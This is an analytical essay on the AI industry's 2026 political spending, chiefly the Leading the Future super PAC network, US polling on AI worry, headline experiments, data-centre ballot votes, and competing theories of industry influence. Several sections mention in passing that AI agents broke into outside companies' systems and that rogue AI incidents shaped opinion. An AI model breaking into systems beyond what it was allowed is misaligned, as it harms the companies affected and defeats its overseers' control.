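A backlash against the industry's political money is easier to document in other groups' spending than in election results. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against Leading the Future's candidates by mid-October. In North Carolina it spent more against Buckhout in the general election than Leading the Future had spent on her in the primary. Candidates who accept Leading the Future's help now have to consider that it may also attract opponents. *Bleeding the Future*, a QuitGPT campaign against Leading the Future, says that more than 50 organisations have joined it in asking politicians to refuse the network's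 money.

### Altman's verdict

A month before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the industry's spending on the midterms was plainly not working. According to InoSMI's Russian translation of the interview, *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), he said he understood why people disliked AI so much and did not believe political spending would change their minds. He said the industry should deal with the problems that actually worried people, but that many of its members showed no understanding of the situation.

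Altman had reasons to distance himself. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the largest donors to Leading the Future, and OpenAI's staff had recently objected to this. OpenAI's position had also changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, notes that three weeks earlier Altman had supported Anthropic's Dario Amodei in calling for slower progress. Even so, Altman's remark is notable because he leads one of the companies the spending was meant to help.

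He also judged the money by whether it made people like AI, but that was hardly the purpose of the election ads, most of which didn't mention AI.

Hashim and Irwin agreed in October that the network was failing, but gave more specific reasons. They thought it had sought donors from both parties and then put them off with partisan moves, underestimated how much safety money would be spent against it, and taken a position on preemption that a series of incidents with rogue AI systems soon made unpopular.

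Leading the Future appears not to have published its own assessment since November. Kovacevich makes the best case for it, arguing that such groups spend partly to send "a signal to other politicians".

### Is the threat what matters?

On this view, a super PAC does not need to win many elections as long as legislators fear its attack ads. It has to run them only occasionally, and its greatest successes are bills that nobody introduces, which election results do not show.

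Fortune credits Fairshake with helping to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was sceptical of crypto, in 2024. Fairshake also spent $10 million that year against Katie Porter in California. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said then that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Even if Fairshake did not cause Brown's defeat, its spending could still influence other senators who thought it might have.

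In 2026 the crypto industry spent about $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won. White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake.

Leading the Future had less of a reputation to lose, and its warning was weaker from the start. Bores lost, so a cautious legislator might still draw the lesson the network intended. But one who looked more closely would also notice that opponents of the attack had spent more than twice as much to defend him, and that he had been little known before he nearly won. Public First was also signaling that politicians who lead on AI safety can count on help.

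Other politicians do not seem to have been frightened. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House had opposed, attacked the super PACs openly and won his race for the state Senate. Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before he won Michigan's Senate seat. But both men chose to speak, so their examples do not show how many others kept quiet. Finding out would require looking at less visible behaviour, such as how many legislators co-sponsored strict AI bills before and after the attack on Bores, and whether those in unsafe seats were more likely to withdraw.

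If the threat did silence some legislators, then under Kuran and Sunstein's theory the silence can end quickly once a few people speak up and suffer nothing for it. Politicians saw several examples of such people in the November results.

### What the network has left

Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, according to Stan. Filings had shown about $34 million across the network in late October. The network probably spent less than $3 million in the last week of the general election, which would account for only a small part of the drop. The two totals may cover different committees or dates.

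With $20 million, the network could pay for two more attacks as large as the campaign against Bores and have some money left over. It could also quickly raise more if Andreessen and Horowitz wanted it to.

The network does not seem to have announced what it will do next, beyond Vlasto's promise in June to keep supporting candidates who want a national framework. Hashim and Irwin guessed in October that it would regroup for 2028 and become much more partisan. That would fit its recent difficulties with Democratic donors, but it would mean giving up on having allies in both parties when Democrats are about to control Congress.

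## Did the public come to worry less about AI?

Americans were about as worried about AI in 2026 as in 2023, and more worried on some questions. Several polls recorded a dip in worry between those years. The dip came after Marc Andreessen's two essays of 2023, so if the accelerationists' arguments had an effect, this is the most likely sign of it. On at least one measure, though, the dip was already ending before Leading the Future launched.

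Polls from different years are comparable only if the pollster asked the same question each time, and Our World in Data, a site that collects statistics, notes that such data on AI is rare. Three pollsters have repeated useful questions. Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited, and its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the answers since 2021. Gallup, with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, most recently in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table gives sample sizes in brackets.

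| Date | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | Gallup: more harm than good | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | | |
| April 2023 | | | 46% (20,810) |
| May 2023 | | 40% (5,458) | |
| *June 2023: Andreessen's essay on AI* | | | |
| August 2023 | 52% | | |
| *October 2023: Andreessen's manifesto* | | | |
| November 2023 | | | 43% (1,989) |
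| May 2024 | | 31% (5,835) | |
| August 2024 | 51% | | |
| December 2024 | | | 36% (1,110) |
| March 2025 | | | 37% |
| May 2025 | | 31% (3,007) | |
| June 2025 | 50% | | 43% (1,112) |
| *August 2025: Leading the Future launches* | | | |
| April 2026 | | | 45% (1,099) |
| June 2026 | 52% (3,488) | | |
| 2026 | | 39% | |

On Pew's question, concern rose 14 points in the months after ChatGPT's release and has stayed within two points of 52 percent since. Andreessen's June essay appeared near the end of that rise, and the manifesto appeared after it.

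In the other two series, worry fell and then rose again. The first Bentley-Gallup survey was in May 2023, before either essay, and a year later the share who thought AI did more harm than good had dropped by nine points. YouGov (2023) found slightly less fear of extinction five weeks after the manifesto than in April, and MarketingProfs, a marketing site, reports that YouGov's figure reached its low of 36 percent a year after that. A ten-point fall is too large to be explained by sampling error.

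Gallup attributes most of the 2024 decline in worry to people over 30, while younger adults hardly changed their minds. If the essays had caused the decline, younger adults should have shifted more, because e/acc spread through memes and podcasts, which presumably reach the young first. A more ordinary explanation is that the warnings of spring 2023 dropped out of the news and people got used to chatbots, but the polls can't test either explanation.

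Worry then rose again. YouGov (2025) recorded an increase from 37 to 43 percent between March and June 2025, two months before Leading the Future launched. Gallup's figure rose between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, with the largest increase among adults under 30, from 36 to 47 percent. The share of workers concerned that AI might make their job obsolete also fell at first, from 24 percent in May 2023 to 21 percent in April 2025, then rose to 30 percent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Pew found that 71 percent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, although Andreessen and Build American AI have both argued the opposite.

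Someone may tell YouGov she is "very concerned" because extinction would be terrible, even if she thinks it very unlikely. In April 2023, at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people than AI did.

### What the trend leaves open

Worry can hold steady or rise even when a campaign works, because it might have risen further without the campaign. If 57 percent of Americans would have been more concerned than excited in 2026 had nobody argued against the fear, then those arguments lowered the share by five points, to the 52 percent Pew found. Industries also tend to pay for campaigns when opinion is already turning against them, so spending and worry would rise together even if every ad worked.

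National polls can also easily miss small effects. If a message reached one adult in twenty and calmed a tenth of them, the share of adults who worry about AI would fall by half a point, which is less than Pew's margin of error of 1.8 points in June 2026.

Britain can serve as a rough comparison group for judging the campaign's effect, since no American super PAC advertises to British voters. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry had grown there too by September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI. Something common to both countries, most likely the news, was probably moving opinion. The comparison can't show whether the essays and memes had an effect, because Britons could read them as easily as Americans could.

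### Experiments with headlines

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning the messages people see. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The experiments tested the common complaint, which Molly White shares, that talk of super-powerful AI distracts people from present harms.

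Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, about either catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

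The table shows how far the catastrophe headlines moved the average rating, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 people, US | Study 2: 3,000 people, US and UK | Study 3: 4,800 people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
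| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that remains statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction, three or four would look true by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold even if all were false.

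Alarming headlines make people somewhat more alarmed. A shift of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 7 percent of the range, which is modest but not trivial for five headlines. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms was a fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of those harms. That fall narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger third study. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe.

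Fear of catastrophe does not seem to crowd out an individual reader's other worries, but it might still do so in a legislature or a foundation, where time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this distinction and treats the institutional question as open.

The experiments are less informative about reassurance. In the article, Hoes and Gilardi give effect sizes only for the catastrophe headlines, not the positive ones. They also didn't test the effect of reading that fear of AI is a panic or a cult, a claim closer to Andreessen's argument than a headline about AI's benefits.

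This design also could not detect a cascade, since each person read the headlines alone. A better test would be to tell a random half of the participants only that most people in their party or profession think the fear of AI is overblown. If they moved towards that view, it would be evidence of an informational cascade.

### Rules, China and the "patchwork"

The industry campaign's two main political messages are that America must beat China and that a patchwork of state laws will stifle innovation. Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to test either message. Ordinary polls give some idea of what people think before anyone tries to persuade them.

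Most Americans want rules for AI even if they slow its development. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), compiled by the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 percent of Americans, and 79 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. The same research found that Americans also wanted their country to advance in AI, so many of them evidently want both. A year later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent would not.

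These questions mention delay but not the prospect of China getting ahead, which a campaign would raise. Support for rules would probably be lower if they did mention it, though how much lower is unknown.

On preemption, YouGov (2026) asked in plain words whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws. Thirty-one percent supported this, 40 percent opposed it and 30 percent were unsure. With so many undecided, a pollster could probably get a majority for either side by choosing how to introduce the question, as the contradictory polls on SB 1047 suggest.

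In the same survey, 75 percent wanted more regulation of AI and 4 percent wanted less. It is hard to say whether demand for regulation has grown, because pollsters have varied the wording of such questions. Fox News did repeat a question about whether the federal government can regulate AI properly, and 39 percent were confident that it can in 2023, compared with 36 percent in 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even that trend is ambiguous, because low confidence in the government could make someone want stricter laws or give up on them.

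### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and sided against the data centres in 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that all 27 measures limiting or opposing data centres passed and all 13 favouring them failed. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large developments. Of the 27 measures that passed, five were complete bans and twelve were partial bans. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory.

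The result looks bad for Build American AI, which had begun its campaign for data centres nine weeks earlier in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Those three states held 25 of the 41 votes, and the data centres lost all 25. If repetition was spreading the belief that data centres are good for a town, it had not yet convinced enough voters to change the outcome. However, the group had not said that it was trying to win these votes, and its ads may have narrowed some margins.

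The towns were not a random sample. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures. People rarely collect signatures where there is no opposition. A statewide survey is less open to this objection, and Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites one from October in which 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building data centres.

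None of this shows that voters feared extinction. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI development among their concerns, and Trapnell adds water and the noise of cooling systems. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. When Monterey Park, California, voted to ban data centres in June, with 88 percent in favour, the arguments voters heard were about air, drinking water, health and utility rates, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

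A resident can hold all these objections and still be hopeful about AI. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57 percent expected AI to be good for medical research, but only 14 percent expected it to be good for household utility costs. Some people who fear catastrophe no doubt voted for bans too, since they were offered no other vote on AI. The results don't show how many voters had that fear and how many were thinking about their electricity bills.

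### The break-ins

By September 2026, AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, and several heads of AI companies had called for slower development. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on 16 September, and Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) on 22 September. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

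The 28-point gap between this figure and YouGov's 45 percent from April shouldn't be read as a rise, because many more people will agree that something could threaten survival than that it will end the human race.

YouGov's repeated question is better evidence. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity by September 2026, up from 42 percent in 2023. The national figure in April was no higher than in early 2023, so much of that increase probably came in the following months, when the break-ins and the warnings were in the news.

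Opinion of everyday AI seems to have moved much less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. Even after the break-ins, more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent).

Under the availability heuristic, people give more weight to examples that are recent, concrete and easy to retell, such as a break-in by an AI system. Pollsters at The Argument, a magazine, had suggested that opinion could shift quickly once a theoretical danger became real. Leading the Future had no example as vivid, and most of its election ads did not mention AI. People therefore very probably recalled the events more easily than the campaign, although the polls did not ask what came to mind.

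Millions of people may have reacted to the same news, so the rise in fear was not necessarily a cascade either. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the public as believing what AI leaders say about the danger. That is possible, but Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in those leaders. This distrust also makes it harder for anyone in the industry to reassure people.

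### Republicans, technology workers and researchers

A message can reassure one group without changing the national average, and Republicans are the group most likely to have been reassured. In 2023 they were more worried about AI than Democrats. By June 2025 the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited had fallen nine points, to 50 percent, while the Democratic share had risen to 51 percent.

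That change came after Andreessen's essays and before the super PAC. It also coincided with Donald Trump's return to office and his alliance with much of the technology industry, which would have given Republicans a reason to think better of AI even if they had never read the manifesto. The same alliance may have made Democrats more suspicious of AI.

The partisan gap was wide by September 2026. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 53 percent of Democrats. Among conservatives, 44 percent feared extinction, almost the same share as in 2023, so the break-ins seem not to have made them more afraid. The president was calling the fear a hoax that month, which may have kept it from rising.

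But Republicans had not become accelerationists. In May 2026, 68 percent of them told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. In late July, 56 percent said it was advancing too quickly, in response to a differently worded YouGov question. The share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 percent in Gallup's 2025 survey to 35 percent in its 2026 survey, the largest drop of any political group.

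The evidence is thin for technology workers, among whom one might expect a local cascade. In a survey about technology in general, YouGov found that 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41 percent of all adults. About 15 percent of the adults in YouGov's April 2026 survey had worked in the industry. In a survey of that size, they would number roughly 165, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so the two figures are indistinguishable. The category also includes everyone from help-desk staff to chip designers, so a few thousand founders and investors could all believe that the fear is nonsense without noticeably changing the figure.

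AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on work. The Next Web (2026) reports Pew's finding that 73 percent of experts expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of the general public. But Hoes and Gilardi cite an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent. That estimate is far from the view that the danger is a category error, though a single estimate can't show whether researchers have become calmer since e/acc began.

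## Which other explanations fit these actors?

The accelerationists and their allies may have written manifestos, funded candidates and bought advertising to start an availability cascade, but at least four other theories could also explain these actions. More than one may be right, and a theory that fits Leading the Future may not fit the founders of effective accelerationism.

### Ordinary interest-group politics

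In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often beat large ones in politics. People who benefit from a campaign whether or not they pay for it have a reason to let others pay. In a large group almost everyone can reason this way, so nobody organises. In a small group, one member may gain so much that he will pay for the whole campaign himself.

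Suppose a lighter AI law is worth $2 billion to a group of investors, and a stricter one is worth $10 to each of 260 million American adults, or $2.6 billion in all. The public has more at stake, but no adult will pay for a campaign to protect $10. If a $100 million campaign raises the chance of the lighter law by 20 percentage points, however, it is worth $400 million to the investors, and an investor with a third of the group's stake would come out ahead even after paying for the whole campaign.

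Olson's theory best explains who funded Leading the Future. Four people gave almost all of the disclosed money, while the rest of the AI industry gave very little, even though it would also have benefited from lighter rules.

If voters pay little attention because each of them has little at stake, an industry does best when they stay inattentive. It should seek quiet access to politicians, support candidates who are going to win anyway, and avoid talking about the issue. The network's safe-seat spending and its ads about Trump fit this well, as do the forgettable names of the AI super PACs, which The Texas Tribune says have "shrouded their connections to the industry". But the Tribune's two examples, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, belong to Public First's network, so both sides in the dispute do this.

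The theory fits public advocacy less well. Someone who wanted only quiet access would not have published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* or paid for the issue campaigns and "grassroots" organising that Citation Needed attributes to Build American AI. But an interest group may campaign in public once quiet access has stopped working, as it probably had on data centres by the summer of 2026.

How an actor behaves when the public starts paying attention is more revealing. An interest group can be expected to try to change the subject, and an availability entrepreneur to talk about it more, because a cascade depends on public attention. After AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, Leading the Future kept mostly to safe seats, as an interest group would.

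Writers on both sides have applied this theory to AI. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Dickinson uses it to argue against new AI laws. He expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and would rather leave AI to courts applying old, general law on fraud, contracts and negligence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies also stand to lose from AI and have considerable political power. They could use AI rules to protect themselves from competition. So the theory does not predict whether lobbying will make AI law too weak or too strict.

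The largest attempt to catalogue industry influence comes from the opposite camp. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways companies can bend regulation to their own benefit, from lobbying to "playing victim". They found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

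These are also themes of Build American AI's ads, but the numbers depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection and in 3 percent of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they identified no mechanism in common until they discussed it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their Reuters sample ends in March 2025, five months before Leading the Future launched.

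### Manufactured doubt

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described another strategy in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). An industry whose product turns out to be harmful can pay for research and promote friendly experts until the science looks unsettled. It can then say that governments should wait for better evidence, without having to prove the product safe.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) traces this strategy to December 1953, when the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings on smoking directly. Oreskes and Conway found the same pattern in disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate. Oreskes drew on their book when she testified to a US Senate committee about fossil fuel companies (*The Causes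 and Costs of Climate Delay*, 2023). A later podcast from the Center for Humane Technology presented her account as a guide to what technology companies are doing now.

If AI investors were following this strategy, they would keep calling for more evidence, pay experts without saying so, and privately know that the danger was real. Calls for more evidence are easy to find. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who wants governments to make new rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI", meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. The paper also prints a passage from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against SB 1047 beside statements from 1965 about tobacco and from 1990 about the climate, and invites readers to guess which is which. But people who really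 need more evidence ask for it in much the same words.

Some evidence also points to undisclosed interests. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not mention. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. The article was later updated with a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. Even so, Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as part of one campaign.

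A study of what companies tell regulators fits the theory of a doubt campaign poorly, because such a campaign should produce a lot of friendly research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses mostly cited websites. They were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, although in public health disputes industry does this more than others.

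Tran and colleagues think it inconsistent for companies to demand evidence-based policy while supplying so little evidence. The result suggests that companies are not trying to overwhelm regulators with science, but it does not clear the industry. Tobacco companies worked mostly through laboratories and the press, and AI companies can also lobby and testify.

The parallel with tobacco also fails in a more basic way. By the end of 1953, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer in people, and tobacco tar had caused tumours in mice. Researchers have no comparable evidence on human extinction from AI, and they disagree widely about how likely it is, so it is true to say that the question is unsettled. A merchant of doubt would say that nobody knows yet, but Andreessen claims to know the answer when he calls the fear a category error.

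Cigarette companies also never ran campaigns warning that cigarettes might kill everyone, whereas several leading AI developers do warn of catastrophe. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* describes an open letter about AI's dangers from dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Public Citizen called the letter hypocritical because the industry had spent years trying to block rules.

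Some critics go further and think the industry raises alarm about AI as a strategy. Kayser-Bril argues that where older industries sowed doubt, the large AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) likewise argues that fear of existential risk has done as much as anything to speed the industry up, because it makes the technology seem immensely powerful. If this is right, Andreessen has been attacking a fear that does much to promote his own industry.

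The tobacco comparison works better for harms that people can already measure, such as discrimination by hiring software, because an industry can cast doubt on existing studies. It may also work better for loss of control over AI than it once did, now that AI agents have broken into real companies.

Internal documents would be the best evidence of these actors' motives. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product", but nothing like that has come to light about Leading the Future or its donors. Casper and colleagues' main argument, that governments will not get the evidence they lack unless companies have to disclose more, suggests another test. Someone who sincerely wants evidence, rather than delay, should support disclosure laws. Leading the Future does fairly well on this test because it supported the final version of New York's RAISE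 Act, which requires safety plans and incident reports. The White House does badly because it opposed a Utah bill that would mainly have required disclosure.

### Sincere ideology

The simplest explanation is that these people sincerely believe technology and markets have made life better and will continue to, and that they would say so even if they had nothing to gain. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats effective accelerationism this way, as an ideology built on "blind faith in markets". That criticism is different from saying that someone paid them to hold these views.

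If the theory is right, the message should have come before the money and stayed the same from one audience to the next, and its supporters should stick to it when it works against their interests. Effective accelerationism fits the prediction about timing, because Verdon and bayeslord published their principles three years before the super PAC existed. Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology is also much older than his interest in AI law. But the election ads were inconsistent, since their message about Trump changed with the district.

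The donors have a mixed record of supporting the cause when doing so creates trouble for them. Greg Brockman did not give his second $25 million after his staff objected. He may still believe in the cause but have decided that the donation was not worth a quarrel.

Nearly all the AI executives and investors whom Pérez-Urbina studied would profit if the industry grew, yet their views vary widely, so money alone does not easily explain the differences. But he also found that some leaders' public positions shifted a good deal over the years, which one would not expect if they held a settled creed.

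Belief and financial interest are especially hard to separate in venture capital, which Belsunces Gonçalves argues depends on stories about a distant future. An investor who did not believe such stories would probably have chosen another career, so nobody can observe what Andreessen would think if he were not an investor.

Kuran and Sunstein expect most availability entrepreneurs to be more or less sincere, so sincere belief is not a complete alternative to their account. Sincerity explains why people hold a view, but not how they spread it, which is what the account covers. A believer who publishes an argument and does nothing more to promote it is not an availability entrepreneur.

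Effective accelerationists have an unusual reason to do more than that if they accept hyperstition, the idea from Nick Land's circle that believing a fiction can make it real. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes Land's remark that capitalist economies are very sensitive to hyperstition because confidence helps them grow. A sincere follower of Land would therefore try to start cascades, so evidence of sincerity would not count against the label.

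### Risk signals that fade without a plan

The last theory does not require anyone to have a strategy. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why a small accident sometimes causes an enormous reaction while a serious hazard causes almost none. They compared society to a stereo receiver. News of a danger passes through "stations", such as scientists, public agencies, reporters, activists and groups of friends. Each station picks out part of the signal, makes it stronger or weaker, and passes it on.

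The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 probably killed nobody, but it led to stricter rules and more opposition to nuclear power everywhere. Radon in houses, smoking and driving without a seat belt caused little concern relative to the number of people they killed. Kasperson and colleagues call this muted response "attenuation", and they think people need some of it because nobody could cope with worrying about every danger.

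A person or organisation that passes on information about a risk can play down part of it without meaning to. In 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency was studying EDB, a pesticide that was also an additive in leaded petrol. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was anxious about them, although it knew that many people were breathing EDB from car exhaust. Politicians and reporters then heard about the tainted food but not about the air.

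Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people with no stake in calming the public will help to calm it. Molly White, for example, opposes the industry's political spending but thinks that talk of super-powerful AI distracts from present harms, a view that weakens warnings of extinction. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, think it is meaningless to put a probability on the danger from artificial general intelligence. A consultant who leaves AI out of an ad because voters care more about Trump also weakens warnings about AI.

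The fall in worry after 2023 also fits this theory, if it happened because the warnings of spring 2023 dropped out of the news. Favorable coverage of AI probably did not cause it. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a large study of headlines about AI, in which most were neutral and the rest were more often negative than positive.

*Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested part of the theory in an experiment with 491 people, who read about using a chatbot for health questions. Some read material that stressed its convenience, and others read about wrong answers and missed warning signs. The second group thought the chatbot was riskier, but on average they liked the idea of using it just as much and were just as willing to try it. A message can apparently change how dangerous people think AI is without changing what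 they want to do about it. The experiment had no neutral group, so it isn't clear whether the warnings alarmed people or the material about convenience reassured them.

Planned campaigns leave traces such as contracts, payments and tracked links, while the ordinary fading of opinion does not. The posts that influencers shared through Urban Legend's links were clearly planned. But most changes in national opinion have left no such traces, and the explanation that nobody planned them is at least as good as any other.

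The theory has a weakness that Kuran and Sunstein's does not. Kuran and Sunstein compare what people believe with the best evidence, so they can say that a cascade led people into error. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk that society distorts, which makes it hard to say that a signal has become too weak. They are inconsistent about this, since they also warn that attenuation can lead people to underestimate a hazard. They call their work a framework and leave open whether it will ever predict how the public will react to a new danger.

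### Is the label just an insult?

Calling someone an availability entrepreneur can be a way to avoid answering their argument. Whatever Andreessen hoped to gain by saying that AI will not harm anyone, his motives don't affect whether the claim is true. The label makes a person sound like a manipulator, which makes it easier to commit the ad hominem fallacy of attacking the speaker instead of the claim.

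The best reply is that motive does matter when people rely on someone's word, though it doesn't matter when they can check his argument. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{he says so})}{P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{he says so})} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{dangerous})} \times \frac{P(\text{he says so}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{he says so}\mid\text{dangerous})}$$

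The left side is the odds that AI is safe after a speaker says it is. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, and the last is how many times more likely the speaker is to call AI safe if it is than if it isn't. If an investor would call AI safe 95 percent of the time whether it was or not, the last fraction is 1, and a listener's odds should not change. If an independent tester would call a safe system safe 80 percent of the time and a dangerous one safe 20 percent of the time, the fraction is 4, and the listener's odds should rise fourfold.

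Reassurance from someone with a stake in AI may be worthless as testimony, but it isn't evidence of danger. Critics who treat every statement from Andreessen Horowitz as a reason to believe the opposite are mistaken. The speaker's stake doesn't matter when listeners can check an argument for themselves, as they can with Andreessen's claim that comparative advantage guarantees high employment.

The reply is logically sound, but it may not help much in politics, where people will hear the label as an insult however carefully somebody defines it. The same is true of Andreessen's phrase "paid to be doomers". Anyone who uses either should also say whether the claim in question is true.

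### Does it fit everyone?

The other objection is that the label "availability entrepreneur" may fit any energetic advocate. If it fits everyone in a dispute, applying it to one side explains nothing about that side. Kuran and Sunstein find striking cascades in McCarthyism, the civil rights movement, feminism, the religious right, the campaign against smoking, the fall of communism and the rise of a conservative lawyers' society. Andreessen applies the idea to almost anyone with a message. AI safety groups also choose vivid examples and memorable phrases. Dickinson explains the demand for AI laws as the latest in a series of panics going back to the printing press.

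Broad categories can still be useful. Doctors call many illnesses infections, and for each one they know to look for a germ and a route by which it spreads. Similarly, an investigator using Kuran and Sunstein's theory would look for people who believe something because others seem to, and for opinions that collapse when a few people dissent. Olson's theory predicts neither, since an industry can win a vote without changing anyone's beliefs.

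The label also excludes more than it first seems to. It does not fit a donor who privately asks a senator for a favour, an ad that praises a candidate's loyalty to Trump, or a company that sends a regulator a dull letter with few sources. All of these are common in AI politics. Birhane and colleagues' list of 27 mechanisms is arguably more open to the objection that it covers too much, because they found at least one mechanism in 89 of 100 articles.

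But this reply works only if someone checks how the beliefs spread on both sides. If safety groups and accelerationists used the same methods equally well, the label would fit both and could not explain why one persuaded more people. The difference might instead come from how much each side spent, or from what AI systems did in 2026.
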